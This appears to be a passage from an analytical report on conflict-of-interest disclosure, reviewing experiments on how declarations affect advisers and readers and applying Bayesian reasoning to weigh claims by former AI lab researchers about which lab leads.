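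## What declaring an affiliation does to speakers and readers

Experiments suggest that declaring a conflict of interest can make advice worse, and that readers often ignore the declaration or even trust the speaker more because of it. These effects could limit the benefit of asking former lab researchers to declare what they own or have signed, which the public record rarely shows.

### What journals and the press require

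Medical journals have some of the most detailed rules. More than 5,400 of them use a standard form. *Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) quotes its questions. Authors must list grants and other help with their paper, plus any financial relationship in the past 36 months that could appear to have influenced it. The form's examples include employment, consultancy, patents and shares.

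If commentators on AI had to fill in the same form, Jeff Dean would have to list Google until August 2029. Geoffrey Hinton could have stopped listing Google in May 2026, three years after he left, but would have to list his investment in Dean's start-up. The form's examples don't include agreements not to criticise a former employer, so someone bound by one could complete the form honestly without mentioning it.

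AI conferences often require less disclosure. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language technology, does not require a conflict of interest statement, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025).

Stock analysts face stricter disclosure rules than former AI lab employees when they talk to the press. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US regulators barred analysts from talking to newspapers that didn't disclose the analysts' conflicts, as Daylian Cain recounts in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. That rule doesn't cover a former DeepMind researcher who tells a reporter that Google is finished. Newspapers usually give the person's old job and sometimes the new one. On X, forums and podcasts, disclosure is mostly up to the speaker or the host.

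The label "former Google researcher" omits when the person left, what shares they own, what agreements they have signed and what business they run now. A reporter would have to ask for these details, but could then add all four in a sentence or two.

### Thin and full declarations

In 2024, seventeen researchers published "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy", which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before committing to far-reaching rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reported in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had company ties the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, which new AI rules might affect.

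Anyone who looked these authors up could have found their company ties, but a busy legislator would have seen only their universities. In October 2024 the article gained a note: "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." The note also said that the article gave the authors' personal views, not those of any organisation. This discloses very little, because readers learn that some authors have other ties but not which authors or which companies.

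Casper and colleagues called the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive they hadn't established. The authors may have thought that professors writing in a personal capacity didn't need to list their companies. Casper and colleagues also wanted governments to act sooner than the article recommended, so they had a reason to look for faults in it. But anyone can check that the five ties exist.

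M.G. Siegler's disclosure about his 11 years at Google's venture fund was much fuller, though it didn't mention shares. Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues' *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions* contains a good example of a detailed declaration from medicine. It lists which authors worked for The BMJ, the journal whose articles they were testing. It also states that one of them, Fiona Godlee, sat on the advisory board of the congress that published the study's abstract but took no part in reviewing or accepting it.

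### How often ties go undeclared

Nobody has counted undeclared ties among former lab researchers. The closest count for AI research is Bosten and Kleinberg's, which covers declared affiliations. They examined 58,687 language-technology papers from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. By 2024 the share was more than one in three. Bosten and Kleinberg count all of these papers as having a conflict of interest, but readers could see the affiliations because the authors had printed them on the papers.

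The method misses less visible financial ties. A professor who left Google a year ago and still owns Alphabet shares would count as purely academic, as would one who founded a company but listed only a university. The share of papers with a financial tie to industry is therefore probably higher than 27.65%, but the study can't show by how much.

Research on artificially sweetened drinks gives some idea of how common undisclosed conflicts of interest can be. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined 31 reviews of how these drinks affect weight. In 13 of them (42%), authors had conflicts that the review didn't disclose. Of the 22 reviews by authors with food industry ties, 18 reached conclusions favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the nine by authors without such ties. The sample is small and the field is far from AI, but the findings show that a missing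 declaration is poor evidence that an author has no ties.

Only 2% of the economists who answered a survey by Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), reported in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, believed that academic economists disclose their conflicts appropriately.

### Advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated more

In the best-known experiment on disclosure, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers could examine jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value of the coins. Cain's dissertation gives the full results.

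Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers in one group also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while advisers in the other two groups earned more when it was too high. One of these two groups had to disclose this incentive in large bold type under the suggestion, and the other kept it secret. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Secret conflict | Disclosed conflict |
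|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but estimators moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions than when the conflict was secret. Their guesses became less accurate, and they earned less. The increases in exaggeration and error were statistically significant. The fall in earnings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), and the extra discounting was not significant (p = 0.11).

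Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict. Some expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. Others felt they had given fair warning, so misleading someone seemed less wrong. A founder who opens an interview with "obviously I'm biased" might feel free to be harsher about Google for the same reason.

People in the experiment underestimated the jars' contents when advisers had no conflict of interest, so exaggerated advice sometimes moved them closer to the truth. As a result, the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. To address this flaw, the researchers ran a second experiment, in which they gave 261 people much better information and asked them to estimate the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein,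 Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed a conflict.

Disclosure doesn't always make advice worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a follow-up in which a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice because they expected people to dismiss anything too extreme.

Even explicitly warning people that a number is biased may not stop it from influencing them. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated facts such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answers up or down, while others read that it was random. The suggested figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. If AGI forecasts work the same way, readers who hear "AGI by 2029" from a lab shareholder may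 move their own estimates closer to 2029, even if they know about the shares.

### Why people follow advice they trust less

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain put 240 members of the public in pairs. One person in each pair advised the other on which of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a separate test preferred it. But advisers with a conflict of interest got a roll of their own only if their partner chose die B.

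When an adviser recommended B without mentioning the conflict, 53% of partners followed the advice. When the adviser disclosed in writing that B was in the adviser's own interest, 81% followed it, although they trusted the advice less. Partners felt uncomfortable refusing after the adviser had explained what he or she would lose by it. Disclosure didn't make the advice significantly worse this time, with 77% of advisers recommending B without it and 88% with it.

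The partners made their choice in front of the adviser. Sah and colleagues found that the pressure to follow the advice fell when people could choose in private, change their minds later or hear about the conflict from someone else. Someone reading a former researcher's post at home therefore has little reason to feel that pressure. An investor on a video call with a neolab founder or a podcast host whose guest has just mentioned owning shares might well feel it.

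In later experiments with imaginary medical appointments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) found a related worry among patients that turning down a doctor's recommendation after a disclosure would look like an accusation of bias. In the first experiment, however, disclosure had no significant effect on how likely patients were to follow the advice, perhaps because lower trust and greater pressure cancelled each other out. The worry also arose with non-financial conflicts. It was weaker when someone other than the doctor made the disclosure, which is a good reason for a podcast host to read out a guest's interests instead of leaving it to the guest.

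### When a disclosure sounds like a credential

Readers can also mistake a disclosed conflict of interest for a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, ran a field study and five experiments with blog posts. People trusted a blogger more when the post disclosed a conflict, because they took it to mean that the blogger knew the subject. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant.

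This result probably matters more for AI commentary than the one about dice. "I spent eight years at DeepMind" is both a disclosure and a credential, and most people read it quickly on their way to the prediction. The credential may be deserved, since industry experience did make stock analysts somewhat more accurate, but a reader who notices only the expertise misses the possible conflict of interest.

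### How far readers discount a declared conflict

In the trial by John and colleagues, disclosure made no difference to expert readers. From 2014 to 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* randomly assigned its peer reviewers to see or not see authors' conflict of interest declarations. The trial covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, and compared reviews of the same manuscript with and without the declarations.

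Reviewers who received the declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from those who did not. For manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict, the average was 2.96 with the declarations and 2.85 without. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so disclosure is unlikely to have lowered these scores by more than 0.05 points. Yet the reviewers thought conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them.

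UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggested that reviewers had no clear guidelines on how to use the disclosures. The reviewers were also scoring manuscript quality, and a well-run trial is still well run if a drug company paid for it. A reader could reasonably give such a paper a high score and still trust its conclusion a little less.

That can't fully explain the result, because Schroter and colleagues asked about belief and also found no effect. They gave 749 British doctors an article on gout or indigestion with one of four conflict of interest statements. The doctors' confidence in the conclusions did not differ significantly between the groups. Fewer than one in ten of the doctors invited had volunteered, so the participants may not be typical.

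Barrios and colleagues found a much larger effect. They described the results of economics and science papers to academic economists and to 1,500 US adults, and asked how much they believed each result. They then revealed a conflict of interest and asked how it changed that belief. On average, trust fell by 28%.

The size of the payment mattered little. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. Control over the evidence mattered more. If a company supplied the data and kept the right to review the paper, trust fell by 52%, but if it waived that right, trust rose by 12%. A former lab researcher who lets the lab check a draft for confidential material has a similar arrangement, and readers rarely hear about it.

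The 28% figure depends on how Barrios and colleagues converted people's answers into numbers. They counted an answer that the conflict "somewhat" reduced trust as a 20% fall, and "seriously" as a 50% fall. When they used the language model GPT-4 Omni to do the conversion, the result was 50% and 75%, so their own values were more cautious. But nobody knows exactly what people meant by "somewhat".

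### What readers already assume

People who expect many papers to have conflicts already trust papers less before they see a declaration. To allow for this, Barrios and colleagues also estimated that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less than an otherwise identical paper without a conflict.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how it works. Suppose readers expect a share *q* of papers to have a conflict, and a conflicted paper is worth a fraction *d* less than a clean one. Before they see a declaration, they value a paper at 1 − *qd*. Once they learn of a conflict, they value it at 1 − *d*. The fall in trust is therefore

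*r* = 1 − (1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*), which rearranges to *d* = *r*/(1 − (1 − *r*)*q*).

Barrios and colleagues classed 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review* as potentially conflicted. With *q* = 0.39 and *r* = 0.28, *d* is about 0.39. (The two 39% figures match by coincidence.) If readers expected only 10% of papers to have conflicts, *d* would be 0.30, and if they expected 60%, 0.49. A ProMarket article accepted the logic of the discount but called for rethinking its assumptions, and described the expected frequency of conflicts as one of the most important.

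By the same formula, better declarations about AI could mostly help former lab researchers who have no financial interest. Suppose, using invented figures, that readers assume 90% of former lab researchers have a financial interest, and that they discount the opinions of such people by 39%. They value the opinion of a former researcher who declares nothing at 0.65 of a disinterested person's. Declaring shares lowers this only slightly, to 0.61. Credibly declaring no shares, no start-up and no funding from a lab raises it to 1, a gain of more than half.

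### Why the experiments disagree

The studies of readers disagree partly because their participants had different tasks. Barrios and colleagues asked people directly how a conflict changed their trust, so the answers may show how people think a conflict should affect it. The journal's reviewers got the declaration in a separate email and then had a whole manuscript to judge. John and colleagues warned that earlier surveys might exaggerate the effect for this reason.

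Citations are a useful check on survey answers because they record what researchers did. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* found that when a change in journal policy led medical authors to disclose a conflict, other researchers cited those authors' earlier articles less. Articles with disclosed conflicts were also less likely to appear in a list of recommended research for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues put the drop in citations at between 7% and 16.5%, well below their own estimate of 39%. They argue that the drop understates the true discount because colleagues are reluctant to punish powerful authors. The citation range is still probably a better guide to how professionals behave than either zero or 39%.

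Experiments on advisers have produced conflicting results for a different reason, according to Cain and Banker's *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Some later experiments found that disclosure made advice more honest if advisers had reputations to protect or listeners could punish them. Cain and Banker point out that advisers in these experiments often knew the right answer within a narrow range, so listeners could later see that they had lied. The coin-jar advisers had a $20 range, so they could always claim an honest mistake.

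Their explanation is convincing, but Cain was defending his own experiment. The article declares no conflicts of interest, which is correct by the usual financial standard. Still, a researcher has something to lose if critics overturn his best-known result. Barrios and colleagues count this as an academic conflict, and their respondents discounted research with such a conflict least, by 13%.

Reputation alone may not be enough. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also used coin jars and gave advisers reputations to protect, but still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse. They thought such disclosure might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

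If Cain and Banker are right, disclosure should work better for predictions that events will soon test, such as a model's release date, than for AGI forecasts. AGI forecasts are closer to the coin-jar estimates, where disclosure did harm. In the medical studies that Barrios and colleagues combined, company funding was associated with favourable results far more strongly in observational studies, which leave researchers many choices, than in randomised trials. This suggests the same caution about AGI forecasts, which leave more to judgement than either kind of study.

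### Rules that go beyond disclosure

Some institutions exclude people with conflicts instead of relying on readers to adjust. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to support the AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models. Its experts must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and must publish a declaration of interests. The article sets no waiting period for people who used to work for such a company. A former DeepMind researcher who still owned Alphabet shares would struggle to meet the independence requirement. One who sold them last week would have a better case formally, but their view of Google is unlikely to have changed in that time.

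Other rules keep people out of particular decisions. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting systematic reviews, tells authors to explain how they managed any conflicts. For example, a reviewer who wrote one of the studies under review might take no part in judging its quality. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee could write about training methods for an AI report while someone else compares Anthropic with its rivals.

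Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, see disclosure as merely a sign that a problem exists, and argue for eliminating or severely limiting ties between academics and large technology companies. They also counted organisers of AI ethics workshops as linked to a company if they had worked there recently. Similar limits on commentary about AI would remove many conflicts of interest, but also most people who have recently seen an unreleased model.

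Adding a second opinion is less drastic than excluding commentators with conflicts. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people barely discounted a single piece of conflicted advice, but gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. The second opinion helped only if both pieces of advice arrived together, each adviser's interests were made clear, and the biased advice was obviously biased. A newspaper could meet the first two conditions by quoting a founder and a disinterested academic in the same article, but it can't do much to make the founder's bias obvious.

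### A model declaration

The declaration below is for an invented engineer who left Google DeepMind in March 2026 and co-founded a neolab.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Past job | "I helped train Gemini models at Google DeepMind in London from June 2021 to March 2026." |
| Shares | "I own Alphabet shares worth $500,000 to $1 million. I own none in OpenAI or Anthropic." |
| Present business | "I own 20% of a start-up that competes with Google for researchers. We are raising money now." |
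| Other income | "I have taken no grants or fees from AI companies or their investors since leaving." |
| Contracts | "I can't discuss unreleased models. Nothing I have signed stops me from criticising Google." |
| Next job | "I am not discussing a job, or the sale of my company, with any lab." |
| Close ties | "My partner works for Anthropic and has agreed to my saying so." |
| Inside knowledge | "I last saw internal results in March 2026. Anything later comes from press reports or public tests." |
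| Review | "Google checked this article for confidential material and asked for no changes." |

Each line is a claim that could turn out to be false, which makes it more useful than "I may have biases". Cain quotes a disclaimer from the broker Charles Schwab warning that the firm, its staff, its consultants or their clients might have positions in the companies it mentioned. A warning that broad would fit almost any research report, so it doesn't help readers judge a particular one.

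The engineer should write "none" where it applies, because readers may otherwise assume the worst. The value of the shares can be given as a range, since the survey by Barrios and colleagues suggests that readers care more about whether someone was paid than about the exact amount. Someone with no stake in any lab could finish the declaration in three lines.

Some people can't complete every line of a declaration. OpenAI's old exit agreement was itself secret, so anyone still bound by it would have had to leave the contracts line blank. Others will refuse to discuss a partner's job, which is reasonable. A blank line gives a reporter reason to ask about it, but it doesn't prove that the speaker is hiding something.

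The publisher should print the declaration under its own name and before the prediction, so that readers know about the interests when they read it. A newspaper with room for only one sentence could write: "The engineer, who left DeepMind in March, owns Alphabet shares and runs a start-up that competes with Google for staff."

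## How to weigh a claim from a former lab researcher

Even with a complete declaration of interests, readers don't know how far to change their minds. Suppose a former employee who owns shares in a lab says it will soon have the best model. Readers could discount the claim because of the shares, trust it because the speaker worked there, or ignore the speaker and judge the reasons. Each approach works for only some claims, but readers can combine them using a simple piece of probability theory.

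### Discounting people with a stake

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues for discounting interested parties. He was writing about researchers and executives who dismiss the dangers of AI. Their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing AI without obstruction, so he thinks they will find it very hard to accept that it could be unsafe or need regulation. He compares them to tobacco companies, which told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to oil companies, which rejected concerns about the climate despite knowing better.

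He also doubts that building AI makes someone an expert on its risks. An expert on cement doesn't necessarily know where a building's emergency exits should go. Similarly, an engineer who spent five years making models run faster may have no special insight into when AGI will arrive.

Evidence from medicine supports the worry about money. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. But if a company's reports almost never reach unfavourable conclusions, readers learn little from one more that doesn't.

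A conflict of interest is a reason to doubt a claim, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Medical research showed that cigarettes cause cancer, and the tobacco companies' denials alone would have been poor evidence of this. Someone who completely discounts a shareholder's praise of a lab is left with whatever they believed about the lab before.

People on every side also have interests at stake. Yampolskiy's field attracts more money and attention if people think AI is dangerous. His argument implies that warnings from inside the industry deserve extra weight, whereas other critics dismiss those same warnings as marketing. A reader who calls both the denials and the warnings self-serving will never learn anything from people in the industry.

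### Trusting people who were there

Goldman's article is about how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Readers can make similar checks on a former lab researcher, such as whether they worked on the model they are discussing and when they left the lab.

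Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use:

- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their ability, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records.

Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a very similar set of questions to policy makers.

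A reader who can't follow a technical dispute may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers can simply be a sign of practice, which a founder gets from pitching to many investors.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence, because laypeople can often check a prediction later even if they couldn't have made it. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Likewise, anyone can look up in six months whether a lab has the top-ranked model.

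In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Mizrahi objects to trusting experts at all, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance, and that they are prone to much the same biases. This is a good reason to be wary of an engineer's AGI forecast, but a much weaker reason to doubt the same engineer's statement that a training run failed in May, because the engineer was there and is describing a past event.

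Goldman's tests can also conflict, and he doesn't say how much weight each should get. For example, a former employee may do well on credentials but badly on conflicts of interest because of a large shareholding, and have no track record to judge.

### Judging only the argument

Logicians have long warned against rejecting a view because of who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* describes the circumstantial ad hominem, in which a critic alleges that a position rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. Its example is a factory owner's study showing that the factory's pollution is within legal limits. The study could be sound even though its result suits the owner.

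Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, used probability theory to explain when readers can ignore the speaker. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts tend to believe it because they have seen those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore indirect evidence that good arguments exist. Someone who has examined the arguments directly has little left to learn from the expert's opinion:

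P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. A pedestrian who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. If the pedestrian sees the sprinkler running, the chance is 90%, and knowing that it is night makes no further difference.

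The equation holds only if the listener can follow the whole argument and the speaker has left nothing out. Yudkowsky accepted that neither condition is ever fully met. An expert is more likely to know of evidence against a claim, and may judge a step in the reasoning by intuitions that took 30 years to acquire. A commenter objected that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought people generally rely too much on authority when they could partly judge the argument themselves.

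That objection is especially important for former lab researchers. Suppose one says that Google will lead because it has more computing power than its rivals and its recent models have improved faster. Readers can look up both facts, so it hardly matters whether the researcher owns Alphabet shares. Now suppose the researcher makes the same prediction because they have used Google's next model and found it extraordinary. The reasoning is fine, but its only premise rests on the researcher's word. Readers need to know whether the researcher is honest, saw what they say they saw and could judge it properly. A confidentiality agreement may prevent the researcher from stating the premise at all, which leaves readers with only the conclusion.

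Questioning the speaker is legitimate when a claim rests on their own say-so. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that casting doubt on such a claim is a response to a statement, not to an argument. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton also considers attacks on character legitimate if they relate to the point at issue.

People find it hard to ignore a speaker's background when they should. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. An analyst can guard against this by assessing the part of an argument that rests on public evidence before looking up who made it.

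### Turning a statement into a probability

All three approaches have a place in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, as judged before the person spoke. The likelihood ratio is the chance that the person would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if the claim were false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after hearing the statement.

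For example, an analyst might give a 30% chance to the claim that a lab will have the top-ranked model within six months. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A former employee who owns shares in the lab then says the claim is true. The analyst guesses that this person would say so with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the odds double to about 0.86, which is a probability of 46%.

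The same person would say no with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. A no therefore has a likelihood ratio of one third and lowers the probability that the claim is true to 12.5%.

The calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 claims of this kind, of which 300 are true.

| Former employee's answer | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 240 | 280 | 46% |
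| No | 60 | 420 | 12.5% |

The shareholder endorses 240 of the 300 true claims and 280 of the 700 false ones, so about 46% of the claims they endorse are true. Their endorsement is still useful, because only 30% of all the claims are true.

Inside knowledge widens the gap between the probability that a former employee would give an answer if it were true and the probability that they would give it if it were false, because a well-informed person's answer depends more on the truth. A conflict of interest narrows that gap for the answer that suits the speaker. Public arguments belong in the prior, and analysts need to avoid counting them twice. If the former employee says yes only because of facts the analyst has already taken into account, the answer adds no new evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1. This was a problem in August 2026, when several people dismissed Google's chances because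 Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, which everyone already knew.

### Why a statement against interest counts for more

In the example, the shareholder's "yes" doubles the odds that the claim is true, and their "no" divides those odds by three. These numbers come from a simple model, which assumes that someone with the same knowledge and no shares would answer correctly 75% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. It also assumes that owning shares leads the shareholder to say "yes" in one in five of the cases where they would otherwise say "no". If the claim is true, the probability of a "yes" is 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.8. If it is false, the probability is 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.4.

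The next table changes the share of unwelcome conclusions that the interest reverses. The prior is 30% throughout.

| Unwelcome conclusions reversed | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 12.5% |
| One in five | 46% | 12.5% |
| Half | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| All | 30% | Never happens |

The stronger a speaker's interest in saying "yes", the less informative a "yes" is. A "no" stays equally informative, because the interest makes it rarer by the same proportion whether the claim is true or false, which leaves its likelihood ratio unchanged. If the speaker would say "yes" whatever the facts are, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 1, and the answer doesn't change the analyst's belief.

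A statement against interest is more informative than the same speaker's convenient statements, but in this model it is no better than a disinterested person's opinion. People who treat a shareholder's criticism of a company as stronger evidence than that are right if the shareholder admits bad news only when the evidence is overwhelming. For example, if such a shareholder would say no with probability 0.05 when a claim is true and 0.4 when it is false, a "no" would cut the analyst's belief from 30% to 5%. But the shareholder would also say yes 60% of the time when the claim is false, so a "yes" would raise belief only to 40%.

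### Several former colleagues who agree

Former employees of the same lab often agree with each other, and counting each one as a separate witness can overstate the evidence. If five shareholders like the one above all said yes and their answers were independent, the odds would double five times and the analyst's belief would rise from 30% to 93%.

Former colleagues' opinions are rarely independent, because they saw the same results, learned from the same managers and still talk to each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For *J* people whose errors all correlate with each other at *ρ*, the equivalent number is

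*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

Five former colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent witnesses.

To derive the formula, suppose each person's error has variance *σ*². The average of *n* independent estimates then has error variance *σ*²/*n*. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average of *J* estimates whose errors have pairwise correlation *ρ* has error variance *σ*²(1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)/*J*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the formula.

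It assumes that everyone is equally accurate, that every pair's errors have the same correlation and that the errors average out to zero. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to errors that follow a joint normal distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve), because it is easy to work with and often a reasonable approximation. The assumption that errors average out to zero is doubtful here. If all five people own shares in the lab, their estimates may lean the same way, and asking more shareholders won't remove that bias.

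The formula also applies to numerical estimates, such as how many months ahead a lab is. For yes-or-no answers, a rough equivalent is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power *n*. For five colleagues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 and a correlation of 0.6 between them, *n* is 1.47. Together they multiply the odds by 2^1.47, or about 2.8, which raises belief from 30% to 54%. Treating them as independent would raise it to 93%.

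Adding more colleagues hardly helps. A sixth would raise the equivalent number from 1.47 to 1.5, and even a thousand would count as fewer than 1.7. Adding an equally accurate outsider to the original five would raise it to about 2.5, if the outsider's errors were unrelated to theirs and the analyst weighted that person's estimate correctly.

Nobody has measured the correlation for former lab researchers, so 0.6 is a guess. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. They all had the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These are correlations between forecasts. The errors may be less correlated, because good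 forecasters' predictions correlate simply by being close to the truth. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the overlap between the pieces of information people use is an especially important cause of agreement.

Goldman considers the extreme case in which one person simply repeats another. If a second researcher is just as likely to repeat the first's claim when it is false as when it is true, the repetition adds no evidence, however sincere it is. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle doesn't hold in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One plausible exception is a follower who chose carefully whom to follow. If an excellent engineer chooses to believe one of ten former colleagues, that choice is some evidence that the colleague is reliable.

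Agreement among experts isn't a good sign of accuracy either. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared expert forecasts with the outcomes and found that agreement did not predict how well the panel performed.

### Speakers who expect to be discounted

A former researcher who owns shares in the lab may change what they say if they know that listeners will discount their praise of it.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it affects the outcome only by changing what listeners believe. A post on X about which lab is ahead is close to cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model, in which a well-informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

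Suppose a lab's lead over its rivals could be anything from 0 to 12 months, with every value equally likely. A former employee knows the true figure and wants listeners to believe it is one month longer. If listeners took precise figures literally, the employee would add a month. Listeners would learn to subtract it, the employee would add more, and eventually listeners could no longer learn anything from precise figures.

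Two vague messages can still be credible, though. Suppose the employee says "small lead" if it is under 4 months and "big lead" otherwise. Listeners will guess 2 months for "small" and 8 for "big", the middle of each range. An employee who knows the lead is exactly 4 months wants listeners to believe 5, which is halfway between 2 and 8, so both messages are equally good for the employee. If the lead is smaller, the employee prefers to say "small", and if it is bigger, the employee prefers to say "big", so the employee has no reason to lie.

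If the employee wanted listeners to overestimate the lead by three months, even these two messages would fail. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Readers should therefore give more weight to the broad direction of a shareholder's claim than to its exact numbers, since "seven months ahead" may mean little more than "ahead".

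Reputation complicates matters further. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models an adviser who either shares the listener's aims or always wants to push the listener in one direction, and the listener doesn't know which. If they will never meet again, the adviser has no reputation to protect, so an honest adviser tells the truth and a biased one always says yes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the adviser is biased, and the adviser's information is right 75% of the time. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, the same as in the shareholder example. Only an honest adviser would say no, so listeners can take a "no" at face value.

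An honest adviser who expects to advise the same person again has a reason to say no even when the evidence points to yes, because a "no" shows that she isn't biased toward yes. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. She may recommend it anyway, so that people will not suspect her of racism and ignore her advice on other subjects. Similarly, a former Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company and thinks it is ahead might say that OpenAI is ahead to seem fair.

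This makes criticism less informative. Suppose the honest adviser says no in a third of the cases where she thinks the answer is yes. A "no" would then lower the analyst's belief from 30% to 20%, instead of to 12.5%. Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their reputations, listeners learn nothing from what they say. Reputation can also help, because it makes biased advisers tone down their advice and lets listeners gradually work out who is honest.

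Chung and Harbaugh tested some of these ideas in an experiment, reported in *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. Experts recommended one of two options to a decision maker, who could also reject both. Experts known to earn more from one option recommended it more often, and decision makers discounted the advice slightly more than they should have, whereas participants in the coin-jar experiment had discounted too little. When decision makers couldn't tell whether an expert was biased, unbiased experts tended to recommend the option a biased expert would not have chosen. The decision makers didn't discount this advice enough.

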